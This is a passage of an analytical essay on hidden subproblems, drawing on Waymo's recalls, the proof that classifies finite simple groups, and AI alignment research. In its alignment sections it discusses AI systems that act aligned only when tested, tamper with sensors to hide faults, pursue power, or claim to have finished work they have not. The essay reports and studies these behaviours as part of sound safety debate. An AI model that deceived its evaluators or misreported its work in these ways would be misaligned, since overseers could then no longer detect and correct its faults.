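If work is measured in incidents, the short list of 100 equally common kinds follows Karpathy's rule exactly. About 229 more incidents cut the chance of a new kind tenfold, no matter how many came before. With the long tail, each tenfold cut takes a hundred times as much total experience. In the model above, the six most common kinds account for just over 90 percent of incidents, but it takes 61 kinds to cover 99 percent and 608 to cover 99.9 percent. If every kind needs its own repair, each nine takes about ten times as many repairs as the last. So constant work per nine is an optimistic claim where the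 tail is long. It can hold only if one repair often deals with many kinds at once, or if developers become much faster at making repairs.

### How rare the rare situations are

Waymo has measured how much of ordinary driving consists of rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of difficult scenes drawn from logs of 6,391,012 miles of driving. An automatic filter, which combined fixed rules with AI models that can interpret images, picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that selection, leaving roughly 0.03 percent of the original driving, or one mile in 3,000. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles. The scenes include a flock of birds and a scooter falling in front of the car.

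A large fleet encounters rare situations often. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and at the same rate those miles would include about 87,000 miles of rare situations. An event that happens to a typical driver once in a lifetime of, say, 750,000 miles would have happened to Waymo's cars about 360 times.

The 0.03 percent measures how much driving is unusual, not how many kinds of unusual event exist or how many of them Waymo had never seen. A Good–Turing estimate would need the number of kinds that appeared once, which the paper does not give. The 0.03 percent may also be too low, because reviewers checked only the miles the filter had selected and could not restore any rare scenes it had missed.

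The filter sorted scenes into 11 categories, including pedestrians, cyclists, debris, special vehicles and construction zones. So in 2025, Waymo's researchers had already named construction as a source of difficult cases, and the following spring the company's cars began driving into freeway construction zones.

### Waymo's recalls as a record of discovery

Waymo has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and its filings are a dated public record of those defects. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it carries out recalls by installing new software or restricting where the cars may drive, without sending them back to a garage. Earlier recalls concerned how its cars predicted the movement of a towed vehicle and how they responded to poles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk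 of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

**School buses, December 2025.** American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus, then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software already had features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting behind a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move out of its way.

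Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

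On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed down but did not stop. That day Waymo barred its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of such floods. When it filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent fix.

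**Freeway construction zones, June 2026.** Waymo began taking the public onto freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June, and started updating 3,871 vehicles on 16 June. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

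Rivers reports, citing the recall documents, that Waymo cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and another three on 9 November. The next day a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 service areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

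Later in the month Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and its only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand. Waymo had fixed that fault with software before it filed the recall.

### New obstacles and failed fixes

The long-tail model assumes that once developers see a problem, they solve it. But several of Waymo's incidents were versions of a problem that it had already recalled its cars to fix.

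| Problem | Recall | New obstacle or failed fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on past stopped school buses | December 2025 | New at first, after a software update; incidents continued after the fix |
| Entering flooded, faster roads | May 2026 | New to the recall record; cars avoid the conditions while Waymo works on a fix |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | New after freeway service began; April's measures did not prevent the May incidents |
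| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | Largely the June problem again |
| Moving off despite police hand signals | November 2026 | New to the recall record |

When Waymo announced its recall over illegal school bus passing, it said it believed its recent software changes were sufficient, and it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). School officials in Austin had already counted at least three incidents after the update (The Washington Times, 2025). The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, is examining further cases from 12 and 14 January 2026, the second of which involved a bus on a special-needs route (NTSB).

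On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the defect. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The update may still have helped. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards was much longer and the fleet was growing, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if each car was involved in them less often. The later incidents may also have other causes, which NHTSA intends to determine. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

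The freeway evidence is clearer. Waymo listed 13 construction-zone events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after the June update. The update did not solve the problem, but it may still have helped, because both lists may be incomplete and the number of freeway miles probably differed between the two periods.

Sorting the incidents into kinds takes judgement, as it does with a Good–Turing log. The Phoenix cars missed ramp closure signs, and the Bay Area cars drove between cones. An engineer could count these as one kind of obstacle or two. If they are two, some of the May events were new discoveries rather than a failure of the April measures. The school bus fault is also hard to classify, because school buses were not new on American roads and Waymo's own update had created the obstacle.

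A repair that fails unnoticed becomes undiscovered rework, as in Cooper's model. If the company counts every problem it has seen as solved, it will overstate its progress. The Good–Turing estimate would not reveal this error, because it covers only unfamiliar incidents, and a car that enters its eleventh closed lane is making a familiar mistake. A fleet's failure rate depends on both new problems and repeated ones. Waymo's recent troubles suggest that it may benefit as much from testing its fixes better as from searching more widely for new cases.

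### Success with the tail still open

An effort can succeed before it has met every obstacle, if the remaining ones are mild or its developers can avoid them. Waymo is the strongest example in driving. Its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. In an analysis that Fortune reported that November, Waymo found that they had been in 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

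Waymo did the analysis itself, and it ends before the autumn's freeway incidents. It also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. The American rate is a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance. But injury crashes are common enough to measure well, and the 82 percent difference is large enough that considerable flaws in the comparison would not erase it. The faults involving school buses, floods and construction zones were serious enough to justify recalls, but none of the filings records an injury.

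Common hazards also cause injuries. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off, which is a well-known hazard. A fleet can therefore greatly reduce injuries by handling common situations well, even if it still handles rare ones poorly, and this is probably part of how Waymo achieved its record.

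How serious the remaining cases are depends heavily on what a car does when it meets one. Suppose a fleet gives 500,000 rides a week and one ride in 10,000 meets a situation its developers never planned for. If the car stops safely and asks a person for help in 49 of those 50 cases, the fleet has 49 delays and one dangerous surprise a week. Waymo's staff can help its cars remotely, and the June recall gave them more ability to do so after a car enters a freeway construction zone. Karpathy, who stressed that he did not know the details of Waymo's system, thinks remote help makes driverless cars look more finished than they are, because the company has moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them."

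A car can ask for help only if its software detects that something is wrong. The flooded-road car did detect the water and went on anyway, and some of the construction-zone cars may not have recognised the zone at all. For cases like these, Waymo took the blunter step of keeping its cars away from the roads, including freeways, or the weather in which the trouble had occurred. This works well as a safety measure, but it leaves the underlying problems unsolved.

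Waymo has succeeded if the goal is a useful taxi service that injures fewer people than human drivers do, at least in the places where it operates. Karpathy has a larger goal in mind, in which cars drive themselves at such a scale that people no longer need licences. Reaching it would also require handling every road that Waymo now avoids. He also pointed out in 2025 that Waymo's service was not yet economical.

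### Systems that reason

Some researchers accept that the tail is long but argue that developers don't have to encounter every case in it. People learn to drive without rehearsing every possible emergency. They know what a mattress is and what a police officer's raised hand means, so they can usually work out what to do the first time. A driving system with similar general knowledge could treat most new events as variations on familiar ones, and a single improvement in its understanding might cover hundreds of kinds of event. Improvements would have to be this broad for each additional nine of reliability to take the same amount of work, as Karpathy says it does.

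Patel put a version of the argument to Karpathy. He suggested that much of the past decade's work went into teaching cars to see reliably and giving them some common sense. Modern language and vision models now come with both, he said, so a car with such a model would not need special training to respond to somebody waving from the roadside. Karpathy agreed that the newer models are more general, but said that they still make mistakes and have many gaps, and he doubted that developers were getting "magical generalization" without further work.

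Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* that the main bottleneck has moved from seeing the road to understanding it. In their example, a ball rolls into the street. A system that only detects objects will avoid the ball, but one that reasons will also slow down because a child may be running after it.

Waymo's filings partly support this diagnosis. In the flood, the car's sensors had detected the water, but the car mistakenly kept going. The cars that passed school buses had often already stopped for them. But the school bus incidents also show a weakness in the argument, because the software was weighing one traffic rule against another and chose wrongly. More steps of inference help only if the system draws the right conclusions from them, and they can sometimes lead it to proceed for a bad reason.

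In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) tested how well driving software copes with a kind of rare situation it has not trained on. They converted dashcam videos of American work zones into simulations in which a program can take over the driving, and kept 2,201 scenes in which a replay of the human driver's route scored above 90 out of 100. They trained planners, the parts of a driving system that choose the car's path, on a million scenarios of mostly ordinary driving from an existing dataset, then tested them on the work zones. The planners received perfect information about their surroundings, so any failure came from the choice of path.

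In work zones, three planners that had learned to drive from data scored 17.7, 24.0 and 32.7. A planner built on hand-written rules scored 53.0, and a hybrid of learning and rules scored highest at 57.5. None came close to the human drivers, and the planners often failed to make the lane changes that a temporary layout required. The field already knew about work zones, but training on ordinary roads had not prepared the learned planners for them. Rules transferred better, perhaps because a rule against collisions applies in any layout.

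This counts against the idea that skill in ordinary driving spreads to the tail by itself. It does not settle whether reasoning would help, because the main comparison included no planner that uses a large language model to reason about a scene. Results on Waymo's own rare-scene dataset are more relevant but also mixed. Xu and colleagues report that the best performers in a public challenge entered by outside teams included both large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and much simpler networks. If general knowledge were already enough to master rare scenes, the larger models should have done much better than the simpler ones.

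Another difficulty is that language models deliberate slowly, while a car must be controlled within milliseconds, a conflict that Yu and colleagues describe as unresolved. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second, so it travels almost 60 metres while a model takes two seconds to reach a conclusion. That delay may be acceptable for a ramp closure sign, which is visible from a distance and does not move, but it would be far too long if a child ran out from behind a parked car. A fast conventional system could drive while a slower model advises it, but the developers would then have to make sure that the two work together, and engineers tend to find problems of that kind late.

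The most persuasive evidence for reasoning would be a fleet that correctly handled kinds of incident absent from both its training and its tests. Some of Waymo's cars may already do this every week, but outsiders cannot count these successes from recall filings, which record only failures.

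## Whether alignment's open-endedness makes hidden subproblems more likely

Progress on AI alignment is harder for outsiders to judge than Waymo's progress, because they can count Waymo's rides, recalls and injuries, and most people agree on what a taxi should do. Alignment has to hold for future, more capable systems as well as present ones, and people often call it open-ended. They may mean that no test would show when the work is finished, that nobody has a fixed specification of what to build, or that the scope grows as the systems improve.

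A goal can have one of these features without the others. A company that wants a program with no bugs knows what it wants, but passing its tests doesn't show that none remain. The couple who want a "nicer" house have no specification, though they will probably know when they are satisfied. A mine owner who wants dry tunnels has a clear specification and can walk down to check them, but every metre the miners dig lets in more water.

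### Problems without a stopping rule

The classic account of open-ended goals comes from social policy. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) contrasts "tame" problems with "wicked" ones, meaning tricky rather than evil. Solving an equation and finding checkmate in five moves are tame, because the task is clear and so is whether someone has done it. Poverty and street crime are wicked. A planner who works on them can always do better, so he stops for reasons outside the problem, such as running out of time, money or patience. He also has no final test of a policy, because its consequences continue for years and the bad ones may come last.

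"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" argues that what a planner needs to find out depends on the solution he has in mind. A planner who thinks people are poor because they lack skills has to learn what is wrong with the schools, while one who thinks they are poor because they are ill has to study health services. Nobody can list all the questions without first listing all the possible solutions, so an early plan will leave work out.

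A chemical company is in a similar position before it chooses a process, since it can't yet know which impurities to worry about, but its list of problems settles once it chooses. Rittel and Webber thought that social problems never settle into a fixed list, because each one is a symptom of another, and removing a cause exposes the next. If they are right, the discovery ratio for a wicked problem never falls below 1.

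Rittel and Webber admitted that their division of problems into tame and wicked was oversimplified. They classed mechanical engineering design as tame because an engineer can make trial runs without penalty. RAND's findings on pioneer plants suggest that engineering is not always so tame.

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist, made a similar distinction between programs in 1980. According to Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), he divided them into three types. A formal specification completely defines an S-type program, such as one that sorts a list of numbers. A P-type program, such as a weather forecast, addresses a problem that people can state precisely but solve only approximately. An E-type program carries out some human activity and becomes part of the world it serves. Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady proposed a law, quoted in the University of Washington's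 *Laws of Program Evolution*, that a large program in use "undergoes continuing change or becomes progressively less useful."

Suppose a hospital installs a booking system. Patients then start to expect text reminders, and the government changes the rules on medical records. Adding reminders is a scope change, but complying with the new rules is a hidden subproblem, because the hospital always needed a lawful system and nobody had planned for this work. Both kinds of work keep arising for as long as people use an E-type program. AI assistants are E-type programs, and their users find new purposes for them all the time.

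### A closed goal that still hid work

Mathematics is a good comparison because a theorem has an exact statement and other people can check its proof. One example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem lists every finite simple group, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

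By 1981 the project seemed close to its end (Solomon, 2018, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*), and the announcement came in 1983 (Lipton and Regan, 2018, *A Dumb Group Theory Question*). It relied on unpublished work, including a proof for one of the last cases, the quasithin groups, that Geoff Mason had announced in about 1980. According to *Quasithin Groups* (Aschbacher, 1998), Mason circulated his long manuscript slowly, section by section, so many years passed before anyone realised that it was incomplete. By then he had moved on to another subject and had no interest in finishing it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap with a two-volume proof in 2004, some twenty years after the announcement. Until someone noticed the gap, it was undiscovered rework, like Rattlesnake's faulty design.

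In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a complete computer-checked version of the proof, and the work exposed more errors (Axiom, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Most of the errors were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. The theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026). The theorem itself is true, and Axiom proved it another way.

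So a closed goal can hide subproblems for decades. The theorem's statement did not change, and anyone could in principle have checked the proof, but a full check was too laborious until software could do it. Because the goal had a checkable finish, the search for gaps did end, and the new proof leaves no doubt about whether more remain.

Mathematicians used the classification of finite simple groups before its proof was complete. Aschbacher wrote in 2004, in an article partly reproduced in the University of St Andrews' *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, that they had been using it since about 1980. Almost none of the major problems in finite group theory from before then were still open when he wrote. The unfinished proof had been good enough for a great deal of work, partly because its gaps turned out to be fixable.

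### Whether problems appear while the stakes are low

People who think alignment is especially prone to hidden subproblems mostly point to its growing scope. They argue that the systems being studied change as they become more capable, so fixing today's system may not prepare anyone for tomorrow's.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work well across many fields at once, while its alignment fails to carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and expects it to "break a bunch of your existing alignment properties." If he is right, experiments on weaker systems might not reveal the problems that appear after this change, just as the Oak Ridge pilot plant ran at too low a power to reveal the xenon problem.

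Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, describes a more gradual mechanism in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). A language model learns to imitate many characters from the text it reads, and later training favours whichever of them gets the best results. A weak model can play a robot from a film but plays a superintelligence badly, so training selects against that role. A stronger model can play a superintelligence well, so the same training method might select a character modelled on how a real superintelligence would behave, which could be much better at hiding bad intentions. The developers would then face a new problem without having changed their method.

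In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued against the idea of a sudden turn. He wrote that developers train continuously as a system's intelligence rises, and that foreseeable methods don't require a single leap from low to high intelligence. Before anyone has an AI that can design molecular machines, he argued, they will have one that does something slightly less impressive. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought further speculative work was pointless, makes the same case in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). He thinks that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK" because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

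This is reassuring only to the extent that early systems reliably show the problems of later ones. Suppose ten separate faults could make a very capable system dangerous, and each has a 90 percent chance of appearing in a weaker system first. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten appear in time is only 35 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 90 percent. Real faults probably share causes, so they are more likely to appear together, and developers may foresee some that never appear in weaker systems. Still, ten faults are few compared with the 34 noteworthy problems in the classification.

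Smooth progress can also be fast. Christiano himself expected little time between weak systems and very strong ones.

Hubinger's position lies between the two camps. He considers current models "pretty well aligned", and he thinks researchers would probably succeed if they only had to train away bad behaviour they could easily detect. In his view they have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems, because people can still read what a model did and judge whether it was wrong. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more optimistic but agrees on this point, calling the present "easy mode" in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). Capability may therefore rise smoothly while people's ability to check the results fails fairly abruptly.

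Hubinger's forecasts are a useful test because he wrote them down. In early 2024 he listed three ways a model might come to pursue the wrong goals and estimated the probability that each would cause a catastrophic problem.

| Possible cause | Chance in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned system by itself | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
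| Training with rewards favours a misaligned character | 10–15% | Researchers have met it, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long real-world tasks rewards the pursuit of power | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet, and the most worrying |

The third cause would arise if, for example, developers trained an AI to run a business for years. Such training would reward gathering money and influence, and a system with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to look aligned until training ended. This problem is hardly hidden, since Hubinger and others described it in 2019, but researchers cannot yet examine it directly. They can prepare for it by building "model organisms", which are models that they deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault.

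### Systems that behave differently when tested

The engineers who tested Rattlesnake's prototype never had to ask whether the chip knew it was on a test bench. An AI system might know. Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism includes the possibility, which Christiano quotes, that AIs will change their behaviour "to deliberately look more aligned". A developer who has not solved that problem will not see the others. This is masking, except that here the system under test does it on purpose. (Researchers have already seen signs that models can tell when someone is evaluating them.)

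*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) raises a related difficulty. A capable AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on, for example by making a camera show an undisturbed vault after a theft. In the extreme case nobody can detect the problem, so the usual cycle of finding and fixing faults can't start. The training signal also fails, because people would reward the system for what the camera shows.

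Christiano accepts that such deception could hide other problems but thinks this makes little difference to the chance of success. If researchers fail to solve deception, they have lost anyway, and if they solve it, they can go on to study whatever it was hiding. He also thinks they can study deception itself in advance.

The argument holds only if enough time remains afterwards, because when one problem masks another, people have to fix them one after the other. This matters a good deal if the interval between weak and strong systems is as short as Christiano expects.

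Researchers may also be able to look inside a model instead of relying on its behaviour. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can do a better job of acting aligned, but "not clearly a better job of not thinking about that" as it does so. He therefore hopes to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to keep the cycle of testing and repair going after behavioural tests stop being trustworthy. This would restore a kind of test that engineers ordinarily take for granted.

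### Failures that allow no second attempt

A city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily undo it. Rittel and Webber concluded that every solution to a wicked problem is a "one-shot operation". Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, because a powerful enough system that goes wrong could leave nobody able to correct it.

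Christiano agrees with this but thinks Yudkowsky conflates it with a different claim, that people can learn nothing from experiments before the critical try. He argues that they can learn a lot from trial and error on weaker systems, but that nothing will force them to solve alignment before it is too late. A company that builds a bridge badly finds out, whereas one that has not solved alignment may still sell a valuable product. Christiano thinks this lack of pressure makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

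Having only one attempt makes each missed subproblem more harmful, but it doesn't create extra ones. The B Reactor's engineers could recover from the xenon problem because the reaction merely stopped and the design had room for extra fuel. Hubinger wants a similar margin for AI. He expects some forces in any complex training process to push a model the wrong way, so he wants developers to make good character as stable as they can beforehand. He calls the task "one-shotting alignment", meaning that developers would need confidence in a training method even when they cannot reliably evaluate the result.

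Leike thinks aligning a superintelligence directly might be extremely difficult, but that people need only build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Human researchers could still understand its work, because it falls within their own expertise, and the model would then help them align a superintelligence. Rittel and Webber's planner settles for "good enough" when his money runs out, whereas Leike's version of "good enough" is a handover point that people might recognise when they reach it.

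Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes another modest goal, which is to catch and correct a misaligned model even if alignment in general remains unsolved. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would not have to foresee every fault, but they would still have to detect them, so the plan is weakest against a system that hides its faults well.

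Hubinger supports handing alignment work to AI systems but doubts that this lets people avoid the hard problems. They would have to align those systems first, which might require solving some of the same problems. They would also have to understand the problems well enough to judge the systems' progress. In a race between companies, the systems might not have time to finish.

### No agreed way to divide the problem

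Alignment researchers do not agree on what parts a solution needs, whereas builders know that a house needs foundations, walls and a roof. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares thinks the main difficulty is aiming a very capable system at anything at all. He considers this harder than deciding where to aim it, even though our idea of human values is vague. He also believes that almost nobody works on the technical obstacles he considers central.

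Wentworth blames incentives. He compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, Alice spends months on the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when the visible evidence is misleading. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Bob studies a method in which AIs debate each other, produces small but tangible results, and gets more funding. After enough rounds of funding, most of the field consists of people like Bob. Wentworth doesn't claim to prove this, and he apologises for guessing at other people's motives. But the mechanism doesn't require bad faith, and it would leave the hardest subproblems out of everyone's plan.

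In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025), Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can understand it. They will probably not release an AI while a legible problem is plainly unsolved, but they may well release one while problems they don't understand remain. Solving the legible problems could therefore do harm by bringing the release forward and leaving less time for the rest. On this view, making an obscure problem widely understood is almost as good as solving it.

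Dai's illegible problems are hidden from the people who make the decision, but some others can see them, so they fit the view that planners overlook things better than the view that nobody could have known.

Dai reports Christiano's reply that an obscure problem often has a plainer one as its prerequisite, so researchers who learn to align current models gain skills they will need later. Wentworth, commenting on Dai's essay, argued that work on the legible problems often makes the less legible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, presumably because such training also rewards answers that only look good. Another commenter doubted that leaders would wait for even the obvious problems to be solved. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million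 contract with the company.

A list of expected subproblems can also include some that turn out not to need a separate solution. In 2019, according to Transformer, prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. The leading systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated environments, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games against itself, and it was unclear how such a system would learn what people care about. Developers then began training models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models picked up a working knowledge of human values in the process. Similarly, Deep Blue beat Kasparov without the general intelligence that Hofstadter had thought necessary.

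Soares's point still holds despite this success, since a system can understand what people want without aiming at it. But the success does weaken any argument from a list of subproblems to the conclusion that all of them need solutions. Disagreement about how to divide the problem is evidence that plans are missing parts, and equally that they include unnecessary ones.

### Whether AI can do the extra work

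Even a long list of subproblems might be manageable if AI systems can work through it quickly. Leike reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, which people had mostly written by hand a year before. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. Christiano had predicted in 2022 that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research.

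In the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's agents found and repaired in 24 days what experts had missed for decades. But they had an exact theorem to prove, and Lean rejected every faulty step at once. Alignment has no equivalent of either. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats the difficulty of evaluating such research as a possible barrier to automating it.

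Christiano is more confident that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. The classification fits this claim poorly. The experts had an exact statement to check, yet they took many years to notice that Mason's manuscript was incomplete, and the false assertion of 1986 lasted for forty years. Checking became easy only after someone had put the whole argument into machine-readable form.

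AI workers may also add to undiscovered rework. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) argues that AIs oversell their results and claim to have finished difficult or large tasks when they clearly haven't. Ford and Sterman's simulation of concealed faults suggests the harm this could do. A reader of Leike's essay added that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake and fail to catch it.

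Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks that are hard to grade, but he points out that researchers can already measure progress in several parts of alignment, for example by how often an automated auditor can provoke a model into misbehaving. For the rest, he suggests letting models try many ideas and then repeat the most interesting results many times. Repetition guards against chance errors but does less against an error that every copy of the model shares.

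### Which kind of open-endedness adds work

The lack of a final test doesn't by itself create new tasks. The proof announced in 1983 had the same gaps whether or not anyone could check it. Without a final test, nobody can tell when the work is done, but little work may remain. The lack of tests along the way does more harm, because people build on faults they haven't found and later have to redo that work too, which raises the discovery ratio. So if systems learn to behave well only when people are watching, alignment will produce more rework than the lack of a final test alone would suggest.

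A vague specification mainly makes it hard to tell hidden subproblems from additions to the goal. Suppose developers decide that an aligned assistant should not flatter its users. They may have discovered something the original goal always required, which would be a hidden subproblem, or they may have expanded the goal. Both add work, but nobody can settle which one happened.

Growing scope does add hidden subproblems, because the definition of alignment includes systems that don't exist yet. Whatever makes those systems safe is part of the goal today, and researchers cannot put it in a plan until they know what the systems are like. The arithmetic of discovery changes too. In the earlier model, new tasks came only from completed ones, so any discovery ratio *m* below 1 guaranteed an end. Now let a team complete *c* tasks a week, and let advances in AI add another *g* tasks a week, whatever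 the team does. Each week the backlog changes by

*g* − *c*(1 − *m*),

so it shrinks only if *c*(1 − *m*) is greater than *g*. The table assumes a backlog of 100 tasks and an *m* of 0.5.

| Tasks completed per week (*c*) | Tasks added per week by new capabilities (*g*) | Weeks to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 50 |
| 10 | 6 | Never |
| 20 | 3 | About 14 |
| 20 | 6 | 25 |
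| 20 | 12 | Never |

If AI labour doubles the pace of alignment research and changes nothing else, the team finishes in about 14 weeks instead of 50. If it also doubles the pace at which new capabilities create problems, the team finishes in 25 weeks. But a team whose backlog was already growing will see it grow twice as fast. Speeding up both sides equally cannot turn a growing backlog into a shrinking one, so Christiano's hope depends on AI helping alignment more than it helps capabilities, or on the backlog already shrinking.

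Leike's target, by contrast, is fixed. It is a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability, so *g* eventually falls to zero for the people building it. The AI researcher then takes on the part of the problem that keeps growing, and will face the same inequality with a larger *c*.

The model treats all tasks alike and spreads new ones evenly over time, so it leaves out what Soares and Leike disagree about. Leike expects each new AI model to bring a few problems that resemble the last ones, which corresponds to a small, steady *g*. Soares expects most of the problems to arrive together, when a system's abilities become general. Under either view, a team could clear its backlog every month for years, so its record before that point would not show who was right.

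## What alignment research has turned up so far

Experiments on today's models cannot settle the disagreement between Soares and Leike, but there are now enough results to compare with earlier predictions. Some findings match a clear published prediction. Others match only a general warning about that kind of problem that did not explain its cause. A few seem to have surprised everyone.

### Reading concepts inside a model

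A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers called activations, one for each artificial neuron. Researchers could read the list directly if each neuron stood for one concept, but most neurons don't. One neuron in a small model, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a model has more concepts than neurons, so each concept has its own pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap. In *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023), Chris Olah of Anthropic wrote that his team was concentrating on superposition and that the main challenge after it was scaling up to large models.

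Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to undo the overlap with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the pattern for one *feature*, each *f* measures how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f*s. The penalty pushes most *f*s to zero, so any one word should activate only a few features.

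The researchers applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and examined a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. One feature responded to DNA sequences and another to Hebrew. One of the authors scored how well an explanation fitted each neuron or feature, without knowing which was which. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features, and scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The team said that, for the first time, it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science.

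Two later obstacles were already visible in the same paper. When the researchers enlarged the dictionary from 512 features to 4,096, a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, became three. To their surprise, one of the three responded to base64 strings that decode into readable text. At 16,384 there were many more base64 features. This *feature splitting*, as they called it, meant that the list of concepts depends on the size of the dictionary. They had not foreseen it, and concluded that their earlier theory had neglected strong correlations between features.

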